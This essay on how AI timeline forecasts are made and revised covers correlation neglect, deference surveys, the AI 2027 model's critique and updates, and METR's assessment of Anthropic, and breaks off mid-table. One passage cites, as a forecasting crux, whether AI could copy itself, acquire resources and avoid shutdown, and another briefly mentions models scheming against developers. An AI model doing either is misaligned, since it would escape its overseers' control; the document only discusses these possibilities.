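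A listener who doesn't know that the forecasters have heard one another can get the combined probability badly wrong. Suppose everyone starts at 20%. The first forecaster sees a positive test and says 50%. The second hears this, adds another positive test and says 80%. The third hears both, adds a negative test and says 50%. A listener who treats the three forecasts as independent reads them as likelihood ratios of 4, 16 and 4, and arrives at odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. This counts the first test three times and the second twice. The correct answer is the third forecaster's 50%, which already takes all three tests into account.

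Economists call this correlation neglect. In a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone assumes that earlier people relied only on their own evidence. People can end up very confident and wrong, even though they tell each other exactly what they believe. Unlike a rational cascade, a crowd that makes this mistake can become harder to sway as it grows, because people treat each new follower as new evidence.

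*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) found that people behave much as this theory predicts. The 1,040 online participants, in groups of 40, took turns guessing which of two equally likely answers was correct, using a private clue and some of the earlier guesses. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in some groups, and a 75% chance in others. Using the clue alone, participants would have been right 69% of the time. The last eight people in each group beat this by 8.7 percentage points in the 25% groups, but by only 4.1 points in the 75% groups. Perfectly rational participants late in the 75% groups would have been right at least 97% of the time.

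They then made one change, showing the first 32 people in each group only their own clues so that their guesses were independent. This time the last eight did better when they saw more guesses, scoring 72.5% instead of 68.2%. The extra guesses had been a problem only when the people making them had seen each other's guesses.

The order in which people speak also matters. If the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, everyone else will defer to them, and the crowd will use only one piece of evidence. Judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones. In discussions of AI timelines, a well-known forecaster usually publishes a date first, and everyone else reacts to it.

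### Who defers to whom about AI timelines

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that although it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines, few had worked out their own, and few mentioned where their numbers came from. If so, people were treating each other's views as independent when everything they knew might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that hearing the same answers repeatedly would make them too confident and lead them to think the question was largely settled.

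In 2018, more than a dozen people told one commenter that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. Some of those people had heard it from others, and the claim went back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI did reach the threshold about a year later. Copying a good source can work well, but a dozen people repeating Hassabis's claim were no more reliable than he was.

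Clarke ran a survey in October 2022 to find out who the sources were, and published the results with a co-author in 2023. Ninety-one users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site for people trying to do as much good as they can, named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order. They could also name themselves to show that they relied on their own impression.

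The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, a report for Open Philanthropy that forecast AI by comparing the computing power needed for training with estimates based on biology. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy. Each of these four was named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order but not the overall pattern.

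Even a count of six names overstates the number of independent sources. Clarke and the co-author put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions and arguments. Only Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and the people who said "myself" fall outside that cluster.

The survey can't show how much people really deferred to others. Anyone could take part, so the respondents may not have been typical even of the two forums, and they ranked people without saying how much weight they put on each. "Myself" is the least trustworthy answer, because admitting that you have no view of your own is embarrassing. One reader who thought they had probably given that answer said they really had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. There were probably fewer independent views than the survey suggests.

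People can easily defer to someone without noticing. A commenter on Clarke's post observed that when someone gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, you may think the reasons convinced you when you have only used them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted doing this a lot. Another commenter said the reverse can also happen, and that people who distrust a sceptic such as the psychologist Gary Marcus might become more confident that AGI is near after hearing him say it's far off.

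Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to, or that they have no idea whom to defer to. A related practice is to state an independent impression, which is the number you would give before taking other people's views into account. In the example where the combined forecast came out at 98%, the forecasters would have said 50%, 50% and 6%, which have likelihood ratios of 4, 4 and 1/4. Updating the prior with all three ratios gives the correct answer of 50%.

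Some forecasters already try to report the view they held before deferring to others. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said they had deliberately kept these numbers close to their view before deference, to avoid starting a cascade. Deferring made their distribution a little wider and its median later. They said they couldn't separate the two views completely, since they had formed their own by talking to many people.

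### When only one side argues

Independent impressions don't help if people whose evidence points one way keep quiet. If the three forecasters in the earlier example had separate tests, two positive and one negative, the correct answer would be 50%. But if the two with positive results stayed silent for fear of speeding up AGI and only the third published, a reader would see only the negative result and arrive at 6%.

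The reader could correct for this perfectly if they knew that all three forecasters had run tests and that anyone with a negative result would have published it. Two silent forecasters would then be as informative as two positive tests. But, as in Dye's model, some silent people have nothing to report. If there were only a 50% chance that each silent forecaster had run a test, the reader should move from 6% to about 12%, which is still far from the correct answer.

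One forecaster argued that people with AI timelines shorter than 15 years often didn't mention them in public, or were evasive about their arguments, because they worried about information hazards and because short timelines sounded crazy. The same forecaster had polled readers for both their own views and their views after taking other people's into account. Their own timelines were notably shorter. The forecaster called this weak evidence, which seems right, but it suggests that deference was making these readers expect AGI later than they otherwise would.

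There are also reasons to expect the opposite bias. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, argues that people are more likely to publish short predictions than long ones. It also argues that people are more likely to state a view they think others don't share, which favours very short and very long timelines over ordinary ones. Since then, *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 have brought short timelines far more attention than any argument for 2045 has received.

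Both biases can exist together, because one affects dates and the other affects arguments. People who expect AGI soon have many reasons to publish a date. If they also withhold their most specific technical reasons for it, readers will find that short timelines are common but not very well argued. Those readers may conclude that people with short timelines are following a fashion, and will sometimes be right. Someone whose argument for a long timeline is a list of missing abilities may withhold that list too, so the published arguments on both sides are probably vaguer than the private ones. Public dates probably lean early, but it's unclear which way the public arguments lean.

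The bias in dates is easier to correct. A survey that approaches everyone in a defined group, including people who would never write an essay about AGI, depends much less on who chooses to speak. But it only adds more numbers, and readers can't reconstruct unpublished arguments from them.

### Why not just take the average?

Averaging unexplained forecasts guarantees a Brier score no worse than the average of the individual scores. If three people say 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which averages 0.31, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Averaging also prevents the worst mistake in the opening example, saying 94% on the strength of a single test, because three forecasts of 50% average to 50%. If there were three tests, 50% would be too cautious, but many people would happily accept that mistake.

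Sharing arguments can also make a crowd's average forecast less accurate. If a hundred forecasters are each typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by only 2 points. If they all read the same persuasive essay and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.25, their average will typically be off by about 10 points, as it would be with only four independent forecasters. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe how even accurate public information can do harm. If it is slightly better than each person's own evidence, everybody follows it, and nobody learns what evidence the others had.

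People can defer to a forecaster even when she publishes her reasoning. Cotra published her model in great detail, and other people deferred to her more than to anyone else, many of them presumably without checking it.

Averaging works well when forecasters' errors are independent. This is a good argument for making forecasts before discussing them, but a weaker one for never publishing the reasons, because forecasters who hide their reasons can still copy each other's dates. Participants in Dasaratha and He's study never saw each other's reasons, but their errors still became correlated.

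A published model also lets people find and fix a shared error. Clarke gives the example of someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030. If one of the framework's assumptions turns out to be wrong, readers know to recheck every forecast built on it, whereas a bare "2030" would stay in the average.

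## Do forecasts become more accurate when reasons are shared?

When a forecaster publishes an argument, readers may find a mistake in it, but they may also miss it or talk the forecaster out of something true. Psychologists have tested whether the exchange helps on balance. The most direct experiments use the Delphi method, in which panel members answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Some panels see only numbers, such as the median answer, while others also see the members' reasons.

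*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people's first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Most of these experiments gave the panels numbers without reasons. They show that seeing other people's answers helps, which is somewhat reassuring for readers of unexplained AI timelines, but they provide little evidence about whether sharing arguments helps.

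Few experiments have directly compared panels that share reasons with panels that don't. In 1996 Rowe and Wright gave some panels the median forecast and anonymous reasons, gave others only statistics, and asked a third set to forecast again with no feedback. Accuracy improved most in the panels that saw reasons, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. In an earlier experiment by Roger Best (1974), reasons made a panel significantly more accurate on one of two questions.

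Sharing reasons may improve forecasts mainly by showing forecasters when to ignore the crowd. Suppose a panel's median date for AGI is 2035, and a forecaster with a different date learns that most of the 2035 answers assume a shortage of chips. The forecaster can check whether a shortage is likely and, if it isn't, has good grounds not to move towards the median. Someone who saw only the median would have to decide whether to move without knowing about that assumption.

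### Teams, markets and facts that nobody mentions

The Good Judgment Project found a clearer benefit. Its researchers recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, such as elections and wars, in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. They randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to join online teams, where they could share information and argue. *Superforecasting*, by project co-leader Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that teamwork improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

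The accuracy of teams can't be credited entirely to shared reasons, because team members also saw each other's numbers and may have tried harder with teammates watching. Comparing teams with prediction markets addresses part of this problem, since traders can see from the price what other people believe but not why. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports an experiment that assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to polls, where they forecast alone or in teams, and followed 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team forecasts beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for poor calibration. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, which is mildly encouraging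 for AI timelines, although those questions lasted months rather than decades.

Groups often fail to share important information even when they can talk freely. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the best candidate's good points among the members so that each person's information favoured somebody else, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. These groups still had every fact between them, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

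Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already knows, partly because more people can bring them up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also prefer to mention facts that support what they already think. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, in which the facts needed to find the right answer were split among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had full information. Meeting in person or online made no difference.

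Secrecy about AI timelines may harm forecasts less than it seems to, because an ordinary discussion would not bring out everything people know. If one engineer knows something unusual and twenty forecasters know METR's graph of time horizons, the group will probably spend most of its time discussing the graph, even if the engineer is free to talk. A written model helps because its list of assumptions can include ones that only its author would have thought of.

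These results apply best to AI questions that resolve within about a year, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete by December. As in the tournament, people forecasting these questions have different relevant information, and they soon learn whose arguments deserved attention. Groups forecasting when AGI will arrive don't get that feedback. The hidden-profile experiments also guaranteed that each group had enough information to find the answer, whereas AGI's arrival may depend on something nobody knows yet.

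### Four months of argument about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether arguments could change minds about longer-range questions. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in these fields and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

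The two groups barely persuaded each other about AI, despite spending months reading each other's reasons. In the tournament's first report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that happened.

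| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Yet they were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts tended to expect more change, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. For example, the median expert forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

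The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. The tournament had no comparison group whose members kept their reasons to themselves, so nobody knows whether the arguing made these forecasts better or worse.

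The scores also did not show who was right about the long run. People's short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so a superforecaster who wanted to defer to the most accurate people in the tournament would have found them on both sides.

Perhaps the participants hadn't had enough time to understand each other. In 2023 the same institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

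The participants learned that they disagreed less about AI's long-run effects than about how soon those effects would come. When they considered the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100, the sceptics put the chance of AI causing a very bad outcome at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. They also looked for short-range questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even the answer to that question would be expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

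### Evidence moves people more than arguments do

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel called LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of the participants' reasons. About half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, and would have remained even if the experts had agreed completely.

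*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel again answered one of its first questions, about nine months after the first time. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 a technology of the century, and 9 a technology of the millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

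The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, whereas the earlier debates had not produced convergence. News is a more likely explanation than persuasion, because both groups moved in the same direction during nine months of rapid AI progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggests more directly that evidence can bring forecasts closer together. It asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, first without conditions and then supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Under that assumption, the two groups' medians moved somewhat closer, to 20.5% and 18%. They would have learned much less from results on day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI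 to saturate that test by 2027.

A group that disagrees about how likely an event is can thus agree fairly well on what would make it more likely. A forecaster who withholds a full model could still publish this kind of conditional forecast, and readers would then know how to respond when relevant news arrives.

News arrives quickly in AI. In the 2026 survey, the panel's median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

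### AI 2027 and a curve that reaches infinity

The forecast behind *AI 2027* is the best-documented case of an AI timeline changing in public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out on 3 April 2025 with research supplements that included a timeline model and the code to run it. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

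According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the *AI 2027* scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model. The physicist could do this without special knowledge of AI companies because the model was only about 300 lines of code.

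The version of the model that assumed faster-than-exponential growth had the most striking fault, because it predicted that AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks in less than four years. It started with 15-minute tasks, which AI could complete with 80% reliability. The first doubling of task length took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for n doublings is therefore 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which stays below 45 however large n becomes.

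This made the forecast insensitive to assumptions that should matter. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a month and a half, which requires about 10 doublings, or 29 months. Eli Lifland thought it would need to handle tasks that take ten years, which requires about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Their task lengths differed by a factor of 80, but their dates were only eight months apart. With ordinary exponential growth, the dates would have been more than two years apart. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

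The forecasters had given little reason to prefer this curve to many other curves that grow faster than exponentially, although it can be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as the critic acknowledged. They had also fixed the 10% figure without any uncertainty, even though it was one of the most important numbers in the model. One of their arguments for accelerating growth was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. This counts against their conclusion, because shortening the delay makes progress look faster than it is as public releases catch up.

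Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays and make several changes to the model's description, though he still disagreed with the critic about method. An updated version that added uncertainty to the 10% figure had appeared by then.

The critic later helped to correct LEAP as well. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers noticed an error in how it had framed one question. The question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgment, which is different from asking how likely an event is. Someone who is sure that 30% of a panel will call AI progress rapid may still think rapid progress very unlikely.

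### The repaired model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the old model with one that forecast full automation of coding roughly three years later than its predecessor. The forecast changed mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. The critic had also drawn attention to this speedup in the old model, because it greatly shortened the forecast.

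The new model's main milestone was an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 these had moved to mid 2028 and mid 2030, and Kokotajlo (2026) listed four causes:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
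- Several new AI models had continued the fast trend since 2024.
- Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had been so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he now thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks of only one year, instead of three.

The last change depended more on judgment than on measurement, but a reader can still roughly estimate its effect. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, removing them brings the date forward by about six months, or around a third of the total change. The real model is more complicated, but a reader who wasn't impressed by Opus 4.6 could add most of those months back to the forecast.

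In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a method that depended much less on the shape of the time-horizon curve. It acknowledges that people strongly disagree about that shape and that it's unclear what length of task, if any, would show that coding had been automated. The new method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast.

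The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. A reader who disagrees can redo the calculation. If engineers are only 1.2 times as fast today, as METR's more cautious evidence suggests, the date becomes May 2029. If they are four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, it becomes September 2027.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead share this model, but their overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Halstead. Most of their reasoning was public, though one of Kokotajlo's inputs was a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo also chose a doubling time of five months, instead of the 3.6 months that staff surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Because he disclosed this, anyone who trusts the surveys more can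 use 3.6 months and get November 2027 from the simple method.

Publishing a scenario with dated predictions also allowed people to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, raised their early estimate of progress from 65% of the predicted pace to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The August update gave 70–90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI's effect on productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both sides could be right, because some predictions have done better than others and a single average doesn't show the difference.

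### A surprise in November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports their calculation that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

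The authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

In one method, they kept only the old model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the date became later, because progress in the remaining futures was accelerating less sharply. Simpler methods mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028.

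This error was hard to locate, unlike the infinite curve. Testing several explanations for the model's failure led to no firm conclusion. When a model has many connected parts, several different changes can each fix the same failure.

| When | What changed | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Lifland agreed to remove a faulty argument for accelerating growth | An outside critic |
| December 2025 | The forecast for full automation of coding moved about three years later | The authors expected less speedup from AI in the meantime |
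| April 2026 | Medians for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier | New measurements, and Kokotajlo's view of Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | These medians moved slightly earlier again | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | The authors came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The critic clearly improved the argument, but it's less clear that the criticism led to a better date. If the November forecast is right, the faulty model of April 2025 gave better dates than the one that replaced it. The December change in particular reduced how much AI was expected to speed up research, and METR's report later surprised the authors on that same point. The original model may have been close only because its errors cancelled out, but it was still worth fixing, since a reader couldn't have known that in advance.

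People soon challenged the November forecast too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR's evidence was about automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this may happen soon but doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that is better than experts at everything, perhaps because data from other fields would be slow to collect. METR's report doesn't cover that step. Tadepalli could object to it specifically because the model separates the two milestones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenged the forecast on different grounds, using data from OpenAI and Google on the much shorter tasks that AI completes in their own work.

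### Careful forecasts that were still wrong

Ajeya Cotra has published her reasoning about AI timelines as openly as anyone. This didn't prevent errors, but it let others see which of her estimates was wrong, which a date alone would not have shown. In a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quoted Scott Alexander's later assessment of Bio Anchors, her model based on computing power. According to that assessment, Cotra came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she estimated that algorithms were improving by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold improvement, while 30% gives less than fourfold. She had based her estimate mainly on a single paper about one image-recognition task.

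On 14 January 2026, Cotra published predictions for the coming year. The longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but progress seemed to have sped up recently, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

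By 5 March, Cotra (2026) thought these forecasts for software were already much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 had appeared only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours), but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. Her new guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

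Cotra showed her working, so the source of her error is easy to find. Her median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of five to six months. If she had assumed four months, as Kokotajlo did soon afterwards, the same calculation would have given nearly 50 hours. She had considered this faster trend but gave it too little weight.

It is harder to say which of her two forecasts was better. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to her January median, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Her March guess was about tasks like the old ones, and she had warned that METR might struggle to make enough of those to measure the best AI systems. A forecast with a clear number and a named test can still become hard to score if AI systems become too capable for the test to measure.

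Feedback from other forecasters didn't help Cotra much either. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. After she published this, several people told her it seemed a bit high, including some who usually expected faster progress than she did. Two months later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that 10% was about right after all. By 6 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, she was warning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

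Greenblatt made a similar mistake. In his August 2025 essay for Redwood Research, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 hadn't brought unusually fast progress. He later wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had done significantly better than he expected, and that Opus 4.6 had beaten his expectations again.

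In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had joined LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd blamed two mistakes. He had treated equal steps in a benchmark score as equal amounts of progress, when going from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. He had also chosen numbers halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

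Cotra hedged between the two trends in the same way, and the early AI 2027 critique also warned against trusting the recent speedup. This was sensible with about a year of data. But it meant several forecasters who had published their reasons were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts wouldn't have removed the error. Open discussion may even have made hedging seem safer than it was.

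In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, sooner than almost everyone had forecast. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. LEAP's panellists had written down their reasons at length, but few of those reasons allowed for such fast progress.

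According to Todd, the people who came closest were mostly the heads of AI companies, who rarely explain their forecasts in much detail. They were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to eighteen. They had the advantage of seeing unreleased models, and when progress is surprisingly fast, people who always predict fast progress look good whatever their reasons. Todd worked out the correction afterwards, and someone listening to a company head in early 2025 could not have known whether to double the stated time or multiply it by ten.

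## How much do insiders know that public forecasters do not?

The company heads who forecast recent progress most accurately had seen models that nobody outside could use. Insiders, meaning people with lawful access to an AI company's unpublished models, data or methods, learn of such progress early. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris, who works outside the AI companies at Redwood Research, tried to estimate how useful that early knowledge is. He guessed that having all the private information that comes with a job at a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful as knowing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months.

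The number depends on how much the person choosing already knows. Shlegeris hears rumours, talks to researchers at the leading companies, and is occasionally told things that sound like leaks of important secrets. Someone who follows AI through newspapers would presumably gain more from the job. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he hadn't run a proper survey and said he wasn't very sure of his estimate.

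He also judged private information by how much it would help him make AI go well, not by how much it would help a forecaster. The most important item on his list was how companies train their models to behave safely. For example, outsiders know very little about how companies give a model its character. Knowing more would matter a great deal to someone studying whether models might scheme against their developers, but it would hardly change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters need to know how capable unreleased models are and which new methods work, and he ranked both lower.

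### Where insiders had a long lead

Still, some of his examples would have been very useful to forecasters. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Anyone who extended the trend in public models during that time left out a new way to improve them.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, so a forecaster who assumed the old division would have underestimated how good a model the same budget could produce.

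Private information can also move a forecast to a later date. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. At least one published scenario of rapid progress had partly depended on such gains.

Employees don't know everything even about their own company, because companies limit who knows each secret. Shlegeris thought a technical employee has somewhat more than half of the knowledge that the chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Employees learn about rival companies mostly through gossip, as Shlegeris does. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most staff at US companies had expected.

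Competition had also shortened insiders' lead over the public by the time he wrote. Companies could no longer risk holding back a leading model for seven months, and even when Anthropic decided not to release Mythos, it published test results a month after staff began using the model.

A lead of 2.5 months can matter a lot when progress is fast, even for a forecast about the 2030s. If Ajeya Cotra had been able to see that far ahead when she made her January 2026 predictions, she would have known about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that soon led her to revise them. An Anthropic employee might well have known about it in January, though an OpenAI employee might not have.

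Shlegeris expected insiders' advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow much larger. If one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it solidly ahead, it would face less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own use. Insiders might also gossip less. Even if outsiders learned of new work after the same delay as before, they would be further behind, because more would happen each month. He worried that companies may be most secretive when the information matters most.

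### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A few months later, outsiders got an unusually close look at a company whose AI was speeding up its research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

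*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, including test scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on the company's records of how good they were.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered this very uncertain.

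| What METR estimated | Multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
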